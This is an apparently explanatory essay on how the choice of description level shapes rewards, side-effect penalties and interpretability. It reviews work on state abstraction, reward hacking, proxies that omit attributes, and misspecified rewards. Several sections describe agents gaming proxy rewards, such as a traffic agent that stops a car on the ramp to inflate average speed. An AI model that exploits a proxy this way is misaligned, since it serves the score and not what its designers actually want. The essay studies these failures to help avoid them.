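# How the chosen level of description shapes reward, side effects and interpretability

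## What a level of description is

A level of description is a choice of which differences between situations to record and which to ignore. A forecast that gives only "wet" or "dry" puts drizzle and a downpour in the same category, while a forecast in millimetres distinguishes them, and both can be correct. Philosophers use the idea to ask how biology or economics relates to physics, and physicists use it to get from the motion of single particles to quantities like temperature.

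In artificial intelligence, at least four kinds of work involve choosing a level of description. An engineer who writes a reward, the numerical score that a learning machine is built to maximise, has to decide which outcomes count as the same. So does anyone who penalises a robot for side effects, meaning changes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network have to pick the units in which to describe its activity, and whoever grades a chatbot's answers has to decide which differences between them earn different marks. People often make these choices without noticing. A different choice can reverse the result or leave it unchanged, so it is important to know when each happens, and whether any level is right regardless of who is choosing.

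### From particles to features

A *microstate* is a complete specification of a system. For a room containing a vase and a robot that may knock it over, the microstate is the position of every particle in the room. For a simulated world made of squares, it is the contents of every square. Nobody works with the microstates of a real room. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, has set out a hierarchy that leads from microstates to the descriptions people use. Each level is a function of the one before.

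The microstate determines an *observation*, such as the pixels of a camera image. A *coarse-graining* divides the possible observations into groups called *macrostates*, and all the observations in a group count as the same situation. The coarse-graining at the top of the hierarchy factorises into *features*, which are variables that describe the world, such as the colour of the vase or its position. "Factorises" means that giving a value for each feature specifies a macrostate, so two colours and three positions make six macrostates.

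A difference lost at one step cannot be recovered at a later one. If a camera produces the same image whether or not the air contains a poisonous gas, no grouping of the images, however fine, will separate the safe room from the deadly one. Some losses are welcome. The camera also doesn't record the positions of air molecules, and a cleaning robot's score shouldn't depend on them.

Each microstate produces one observation, so any grouping of observations also groups the microstates. Most of the theory omits the camera and groups microstates directly.

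### Finer, coarser and neither

Christian List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level of description mathematically as an equivalence relation on a set of possibilities. This is a rule that fixes whether any two possibilities count as the same. The rule sorts the possibilities into groups, with each possibility in exactly one group. List credits the construction to the philosopher David Lewis, who spoke of "subject matters". If the subject matter is biology, two possible worlds count as the same if they agree in every biological property, even if they differ in other ways.

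Researchers in machine learning use the same construction. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write φ(s) for the group into which a description φ puts the state s. A description φ₁ is finer than φ₂ if, for every pair of states s and s′,

φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′) ⇒ φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′).

In words, if φ₁ groups two states together, φ₂ does too. We then call φ₁ a *refinement* of φ₂, because it splits some of φ₂'s groups and never merges any. The names given to the groups don't matter. Vereecken and colleagues use the example of a grid world with five squares. Numbering the squares from 1 to 5 gives the same description as labelling them with coordinates, because the groups are the same.

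The finest description puts every state in its own group, and the coarsest puts all states in a single group, so that nothing that happens changes the description. Some descriptions between these extremes cannot be ranked by fineness. Suppose the vase may be blue or green, and may stand on a table or on a shelf. A description that records only colour treats a blue vase on the table and a blue vase on the shelf as the same, while one that records only location distinguishes them. But the location description treats a blue vase and a green vase on the table as the same, and the colour description distinguishes those, so neither is finer than the other.

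List gives the example of biology and geology, which may both be coarser than physics although neither is coarser than the other. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the overwhelming majority of possible groupings may be incomparable in this way. Any two descriptions can be refined by a third that records everything either of them records (colour and location together, for example, give four groups). So one can always use a finer description by accepting more states, but one often can't choose the finer of two given descriptions, because neither is finer.

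List also gives a linguistic version, in which a level is a language, and one language reduces to another if every sentence in the first has an equivalent translation in the second. Translation becomes a practical problem when an agent's picture of the world changes and the terms of its old goal have no counterpart in the new picture. People in AI safety call this an ontological crisis.

### Three descriptions of one vase

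Three descriptions of the vase make these relations concrete.

- A has two states: intact and broken.
- B has three: intact blue, intact green and broken.
- C has nine: intact, and eight arrangements of the pieces on the floor.

B refines A by splitting "intact" into two states, which separates a blue vase from a green one. C refines A by splitting "broken" into eight states, which separates one heap of shards from another. Neither B nor C makes the other's distinction, so they are incomparable, even though C has three times as many states. The coarsest description that refines both has ten states, two intact and eight broken.

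Most people who worry about the vase would say that A records the only difference that matters here. But a formula that counts states or averages over them can give a different number under each description, as some penalties for side effects do.

### Acting on a description

Much of the work on rewards and side effects belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes the usual model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an *action* in its current *state*, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ,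 where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

An agent that works from a coarse-graining has to behave the same way in every state within a group. Often this doesn't hurt its performance. Abel describes a wide hallway with an exit at the far end, modeled as a grid N squares wide and M squares long. The agent's sideways position is irrelevant to getting out. Dropping it reduces the number of states from N × M to M, and the agent can still follow the best policy, which is to keep walking forward.

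In other cases the grouped states no longer have laws of their own. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which an agent's first action, a or b, determines which of two middle states it reaches. Taking a in one middle state leads to an ending with reward 0, and in the other to a different ending with reward 1. Merging the middle states makes the effect of a depend on the agent's first action, which the merged state does not record. One can still build a model on the merged states by averaging over the states they combine, but it will only approximate the original.

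An agent can also earn more reward with one of two incomparable descriptions than with the other. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives an example with four states in a ring. The agent can stay put or step left or right, and it earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. One description groups the states by whether their number is even, the other by whether it is divisible by three. An agent achieves a reward of 9.5 with the parity description and 9.1 with the other. (A discount factor of 0.9 and an average over the four starting states reproduce both figures.) Parity is all the agent needs, because it should stay in odd-numbered states and move from even-numbered ones. Divisibility by three groups state 1, where the agent should stay, with states 2 and 4, where it should move, so the agent leaves state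 1 even though it earns reward there.

Which grouping is better depends on the reward, though, so an engineer can't choose between them by looking at the groupings alone. If only state 3 gives reward, parity becomes the worse description, because it groups state 3, the one state worth staying in, with state 1.

### Human concepts

A *human concept* is a category that people use in thought and speech, such as "damage" or "honest". Two situations can share a feature but differ in a human concept, so human concepts are not simply coarser features. If "damage" were a coarsening of the feature "broken", any two situations alike in what is broken would be alike in damage. But something can be broken without being damaged, like an egg cracked for cooking, or damaged without being broken, like a vase with a deep scratch. Even when a vase is in pieces on the carpet, whether that counts as damage may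 also depend on facts outside its present state, such as who owned it and whether they wanted it smashed for a mosaic.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that, for the goal of satisfying hunger, it largely doesn't matter which food one eats, or how or where. Goals also have parts. Cooking requires ingredients, but the cook can get them in any order. "No longer hungry" therefore covers a huge number of microstates that serve the same purpose but may have little in common physically.

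Raman and colleagues model a human concept as a yes-or-no function of the state, so k concepts divide the states into at most 2ᵏ groups. This makes a concept a coarse-graining like any other, which is reasonable for "is the door to the left?" but less safe for vague words. Bittner and Smith, in *A Unified Theory of Granularity, Vagueness, and Approximation*, argue that several classes of objects are equally good candidates for what a vague predicate covers. Anyone who uses description A has to put a vase with a hairline crack under "intact" or "broken", and ordinary usage does not settle which. A vague concept therefore corresponds to several coarse-grainings, and someone has to choose one.

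The vocabulary is less settled in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a single neuron, a direction in the space of neuron activations, an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, and a component of a circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The paper attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Calling a sparse autoencoder's units *latents* and keeping "feature" for variables that describe the world avoids some confusion.

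"Concept" also has a wider sense in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. A network may rely on categories that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues add that most interpretability research looks at concepts people readily understand, leaving the others underexplored. They also explain that even a complete list of neuron activations is a poor guide to either kind of concept, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated.

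The same three terms apply in all four kinds of work, though they pick out different things in each.

| Work | Microstate | Feature | Human concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The full state of the environment | A measured outcome, such as minutes taken | "A job well done" |
| Side effects | The position of everything in the room, down to each shard | Whether the vase is intact; its colour | "Damage" |
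| Interpretability | The activation of every neuron on one input | A property of the input that a direction or latent tracks, such as its language | "Honest" |
| Grading | The exact text of an answer | A property one can check, such as whether the dose is correct | "Helpful" |

People usually work from the right-hand column to the left. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) turns this into a procedure for rewards, in which the designer breaks a task into fundamental objectives, finds measurable variables that capture them, then asks for preferences to fit a weight to each variable. For side effects, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits a penalty into a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. An engineer has to define the states before defining either part.

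### Scope and accuracy

Scope is how much of the world a description covers. A household inventory that marks each of twenty objects as intact or broken has wide scope and a coarse level. It has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, but cannot distinguish two heaps of shards. Description C covers one vase and has only nine states, but it does distinguish such heaps. Mathematically, scope fixes the set of microstates, and level is how the description divides that set. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one can always rewrite a description of the vase as a description of the whole house that ignores everything else, and then adding the sofa looks like a refinement. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an engineer whose penalty missed a broken window probably needs a wider description, and recording the vase in more detail will not help.

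A description is accurate if it fits the facts, even if it leaves out detail. "Broken" is an accurate description of a heap of shards. If a sensor reports the fifth arrangement of the pieces when they are in the sixth, its description is finer but false. Translating the report into A removes the error. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the choice of concepts and the reliability of the detectors as separate matters.

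An inaccurate detector can make a description look coarser than it is. Suppose a detector for a yes-or-no concept is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and two states differ in that concept. The detector gives the two states different readings only if it is right about both or wrong about both, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 by the formula that Raman and colleagues use. The other 18 per cent of the time, it merges them by giving both the same reading. A coarser description would merge them every time, even with better sensors.

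## When a coarser reward still ranks behaviour correctly

An engineer can discard detail in the state description she gives the agent or in the reward. A coarse state description is often harmless, but a coarse reward, which gives the same score to outcomes she values differently, usually carries some risk.

### Merging states

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Description C distinguishes eight heaps of shards, but the robot can't use that detail, because all eight heaps give the same reward and no action turns any of them back into a vase. Replacing them with the single state "broken" leaves the best policy unchanged.

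In general, merging two states is harmless if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of states. Abel credits this result to Li and colleagues, who also proved that some weaker conditions suffice. For example, it is enough for the merged states to have the same best action and the same value (the expected discounted reward from that state onward under the best policy).

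A coarser reward can rank behaviour incorrectly even when the states it merges share the same best action. For example, an agent should press a button in each of two rooms, but the reward for pressing it is 10 in one room and 2 in the other. An agent that merges the rooms and averages their rewards expects 6 from either, so it will turn down the first room for a sure 8 elsewhere.

States rarely agree exactly, but approximate agreement limits the damage. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and ε_T the largest difference in their probabilities of moving into any one group. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n groups, an agent that follows the best policy for the merged states loses at most

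[2ε_R + 2γε_T(n − 1)] / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall. With γ = 0.9, five groups and both differences equal to 0.001, the loss is at most 0.92, out of a possible total of 10. With differences of 0.01 the limit rises to 9.2, which guarantees almost nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, gave an earlier version with (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, which is ten times weaker in this example. Abel's later dissertation has the tighter form and credits it to Taïga and colleagues.

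The loss in practice depends on the task. Abel and colleagues merged states in several small simulations whenever the values of all their actions agreed to within some ε. In a taxi task, where the agent has to deliver passengers, merging didn't reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance fell sharply. The taxi agent gets no reward unless it completes the delivery, which it can't do once merging hides a fact it needs. In a randomly generated environment with 100 states, where many policies were nearly as good as the best, performance declined smoothly.

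### Hackable rewards and simplifications

These results assume that merged states have similar true rewards. An engineer who writes a coarse reward may be ignoring large differences. Call the reward that the agent receives the *proxy reward*, and the one that captures what the designer wants the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent could do better by the proxy and worse by the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted sum of true rewards under a policy π, and J₂(π) for the same sum of proxy rewards. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

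J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy is a *simplification* if it never reverses the true order of two policies, ranks truly equal policies as equal, and also ranks at least one unequal pair as equal. A simplification is therefore a coarser version of the true ranking. A reward that ranks all policies as equal is *trivial*. It is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

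Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], in that order, and the engineer uses the proxy [1, 1, 1], which just counts the rooms cleaned. The table also gives the totals for a kitchen worth 3.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True [1, 1.5, 2] | True [1, 1.5, 3] |
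|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three are worth more than any two. A proxy that counts rooms therefore creates ties but never reverses the true order, so it is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which total 2.5, but the proxy ranks the pair higher because it counts two rooms instead of one. The rewards become hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

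Leaving out a room can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose each of the three rooms has a true value of 1. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. It is not a simplification, because it gives the attic and kitchen different values when their true values are equal. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much.

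Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that the details a proxy omits should matter less in total than any single detail it keeps. They found no simple rule that covers every case, so the only way to be sure is to compare all the sets of rooms.

### Policies that involve chance

So far the robot has had only eight policies, because it either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Then the proxy [1, 1, 1] is hackable even when the kitchen is worth 2. Cleaning only the kitchen, with probability 0.9, has a true value of 1.8 and a proxy value of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic, with certainty, has a value of 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true value is lower.

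Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all *stochastic policies*, which may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial or they rank all policies identically. So no reward has a non-trivial simplification over that set.

The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the agent does each thing. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps away counts as γᵗ. Then

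J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with the same proxy reward. Now take one policy and draw both surfaces through it. If they cross, they divide the surrounding space into four wedges. Both rewards are higher in one wedge and lower in the opposite one, but in the other two wedges one reward is higher and the other lower.

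The probabilities in a stochastic policy can vary continuously, so all four wedges contain policies, and any policy in the last two makes the rewards hackable. The rewards are unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction. Because the surfaces are flat, the two rewards then rank every other pair of policies the same way too.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, even though a competent agent won't use the others. The policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score still fill a small region, and the same argument applies inside it. The argument also applies to policies that are almost deterministic.

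When the set of policies is finite, two non-equivalent rewards may never rank any two of its policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. To find the partner, they gradually change the reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the partner is the reward at the first such tie.

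A simplification also has to preserve every existing tie, which is harder. If no two policies have the same true value, a simplification always exists, but the designer can't freely choose which distinction to drop. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with two states and four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, a reward can make the worst two equal while preserving the rest of the order, but no non-trivial reward can do this for the middle two. Making any three policies equal makes the fourth equal too.

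An engineer choosing among twenty finished models has a finite set of policies. But training usually adjusts a policy's probabilities by small amounts, so the theorem about stochastic policies applies there.

### Rewards that are constant on each macrostate

A coarse reward can respect the true order of the states and still misrank policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line. The true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function, constant on each stretch of the line, that looks like a simplification of the curve.

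Suppose three neighbouring positions on the rising side, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 9 and proxy rewards of 0, 5 and 5. An agent at B can stay there or make a move that leads to A or C with equal probability. Moving has an expected true reward of 5, and staying has 2. Under the proxy, moving has an expected reward of 2.5 and staying has 5, so the order reverses. Giving each macrostate its average true reward doesn't help. The proxy rewards become 1, 5.5 and 5.5, so moving scores 3.25 and staying scores 5.5. The order of the states is right, but the value of a gamble depends on the gaps between their rewards, and the step function changes those gaps.

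This doesn't contradict the results on merging, because the true rewards of B and C differ by 7. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, then J₁ and J₂ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) for any policy. So if the proxy ranks the worse of two policies higher, choosing that policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return. Such a proxy is still hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is trivial, but the loss stays within this bound.

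Even so, a reward error that looks small can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a goal through an intermediate place that is worth visiting only as a step towards the goal. The goal pays a large reward M, but going there commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy pays M/20 for each step at the intermediate place, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there. The error is only a twentieth of M, but it is large compared with the average reward of even the best policy, which rarely collects M.

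### Leaving features out

A proxy that omits a feature gives the same value to states that differ only in that feature. The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen because cleaning the attic didn't make the kitchen dirtier. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies worlds where improving one feature makes others worse.

In their model, a state is a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until it reaches or approaches the highest proxy score that resources allow.

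Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. The proxy continues to reward the shift until the attributes reach about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. They found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

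They proved that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could give up some more of it and raise the proxy further. How bad this is depends on the minimum. Utility will fall below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
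- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns can produce the first condition. For example, it holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, resource use rises at or above some minimum rate, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Where the first condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without permanently reducing utility.

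The number of features a proxy leaves out is therefore a poor guide to its safety. An engineer also needs to know whether the agent can use up those features to get more of the ones the proxy includes.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer who can't list every feature needs to convey about what she wants. They measure this in bits, as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. If a designer builds the proxy from a data set of human choices, the data must contain at least that many bits. In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes, and the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy.

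Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward that reflects no such knowledge. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world to maximise it, so this baseline is far lower in the cases that concern them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

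Their theorem makes two main assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and which outcomes the agent can bring about has nothing to do with how good they are. A proxy that avoids catastrophe must then convey at least D/p bits, where

D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

Here q is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of its result, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that an agent aiming for it can bring it about.

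Roughly, D measures how much the designer must convey to pick out one safe outcome. But the agent may not be able to reach that outcome, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, she needs about a million.

Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues consider a much larger case, a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, q has to be astronomically small, because D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q.

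The independence assumption matters even more, and it concerns the level of description. Under this assumption, learning that one future with an intact vase is good gives no information about another in which the vase stands a millimetre to the left. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, which divides outcomes into groups and takes the true reward to be constant within each group and independent between groups. The bound keeps the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

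They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, which is right if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in exactly the same environments, because reaching the group is then no easier than reaching any one member. Broad human categories seem unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each is attainable with probability one in 1,000, independently of the others. The agent can reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, so 1/p falls from 1,000 for a single outcome to about 1.6 for the group. "The vase is intact" is probably closer to this case, because an agent that can't keep the vase in one exact position can usually keep it in another. The bound is much less worrying if the designer can express what she wants in categories that the agent can satisfy in almost any environment.

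Marklund and colleagues also proved that even a poor proxy can be useful to an agent with limited capabilities. They start from the best uninformed policies and penalise the agent for departing from them. A parameter λ sets the proxy's weight relative to this penalty. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, does better than the uninformed policies. This requires only that those policies sometimes differ in how well they actually perform. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right λ.

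### Limited optimisation

Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, but an agent may never have to choose between those two policies. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 1] and the true reward, in which the kitchen is worth 3, are hackable. Yet a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also best by the true values. It goes wrong only if something, such as a weak battery, forces it to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms.

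Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that are good by the true reward and bad by the proxy even if no agent would find them. As they put it, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest counting only reversals that lower the true reward by more than some amount, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

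Stopping early can help, but an engineer has to know when to stop. In the recommendation example, utility peaks when all four attributes equal 5, but the proxy keeps rising past that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, and diversity and well-being each have 1/14. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, any small enough step that raises the proxy also raises utility. This guarantee lasts until the sensitivities are equal, which in this example happens exactly at the peak. A designer who checks often enough can change the proxy or switch the system off by then.

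This guarantee assumes that the robot is efficient, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain more of the others. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. If the designer can't rule that out, the option with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

Frequent checks may also fail if the decline is abrupt. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An unhackable proxy would be safe whenever training stopped, but with a hackable one, somebody has to monitor the outcome using a description that includes what the proxy leaves out.

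## Rewards over raw observations, features and written principles

A designer can write a reward over raw sensor readings, over features such as "this square is grass", or as a sentence such as "do what's best for humanity". All three can work in situations the designer anticipated, but they fail in different ways when the agent encounters something new.

### Unforeseen lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares raw readings with features in a small simulated world. A robot moves over a grid whose squares are dirt, grass, lava or a target. Its designer, Alice, wants it to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass. She would also want it to avoid lava, but she forgets that lava might exist. She writes the reward for a training map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the robot then has to cross a map that is 5 per cent lava.

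The robot can't see the terrain directly. Each square gives it 50 numbers, which vary randomly around averages that depend on the terrain. Alice has in mind a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she can build it in two ways:

- Over raw readings, she collects 1,000 examples of the three terrains and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
- Over features, she trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then attaches the three rewards to the labels.

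The classifier coarse-grains the readings into three groups. None is for lava, so every lava square has to go into one of those three.

A literal robot maximises the reward it has. Both versions give lava an arbitrary value, so both can lead the robot into it, but the feature version did worse. The classifier labels squares one at a time, and there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava square as a target, which is enough to attract the robot.

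Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a cautious robot, which treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w* the weights she would have wanted, and φ the total features that the robot should expect to collect on the training map if it maximises w̃. The robot assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ),

so Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training map. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The training map has no lava, so a reward that heavily penalises lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples several of these possible rewards and plans its route by the worst case.

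With raw readings, the cautious robot avoided the lava even though nobody had given it a way to recognise lava. It did worse with the classifier. It was looking for a linear formula over the 50 numbers, but a reward attached to labels isn't linear in those numbers. The robot therefore had to find a formula that roughly matched the behaviour on the training map and also work out where that formula was uncertain.

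Raw readings are sometimes the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect their method to do badly if the readings are amounts of red, green and blue. A linear formula gives a colour halfway between two others a reward halfway between theirs, so it can't penalise orange lava while rewarding both a red target and a yellow path.

A cautious robot's choices can even depend on where a feature's zero is set, though this doesn't change how the states are grouped. Suppose there is one feature, and its weight may be −1 or 2. Action a has a feature value of 1 and action b has 0. The worst-case reward is −1 for a and 0 for b, so the robot chooses b. Now subtract 1 from both feature values. The worst-case reward becomes 0 for a and −2 for b, so the robot chooses a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this by measuring every reward relative to a reference point, and the average feature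 values from training worked best as that point. Their robot still avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would be valuable.

### Choosing the wrong features

Alice's features lacked a category, but a designer can also choose features that are easy to measure and stand for the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies in four simulations and sorted them into three types. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right outcomes but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses different outcomes to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time to measure congestion. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right thing only in some places or at some times.

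They trained agents on each proxy, scored them by the true reward, and made the agents' networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
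| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid-19 policy | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Covid-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Atari game | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

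Three of the four ontological proxies failed, compared with one of the four misweighted ones. Nine hand-made examples can't establish how often each type fails. The types also overlap. For example, ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

The traffic example shows how a reasonable-looking feature, average speed, can fail. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth, which the agent controls, is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine can travel at 25, and the average rises to 22.5 even though the tenth car never joins the highway. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car.

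In the Covid-19 simulation, larger networks tightened social distancing earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

The insulin example depends on whose preferences define the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. For a patient who cared only about health, the proxy would be the true reward.

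In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks scored higher despite the penalty on shooting, because they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. A wrong feature may do no harm if pursuing it also brings about the right outcome. Almost any inexact proxy is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, but four of these nine proxies did no damage as the networks grew.

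Pan and colleagues also varied measures of capability other than network size, including how precisely the traffic agent could control acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More Covid-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. So a finer description of its actions or observations can make an agent worse if its reward leaves out something important. Longer training also lowered the true reward in the Atari game with the misweighted proxy, which larger networks hadn't done.

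These failures would be hard to predict from early tests. Four of the five were sudden, and in most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even in trained agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did at best slightly better than chance on at least one task.

### Broad and specific principles

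With a written principle, a language model determines which features of an answer matter. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for this, a model receives a question, two possible answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers use many such choices to train a *preference model*, which scores any single answer. That score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

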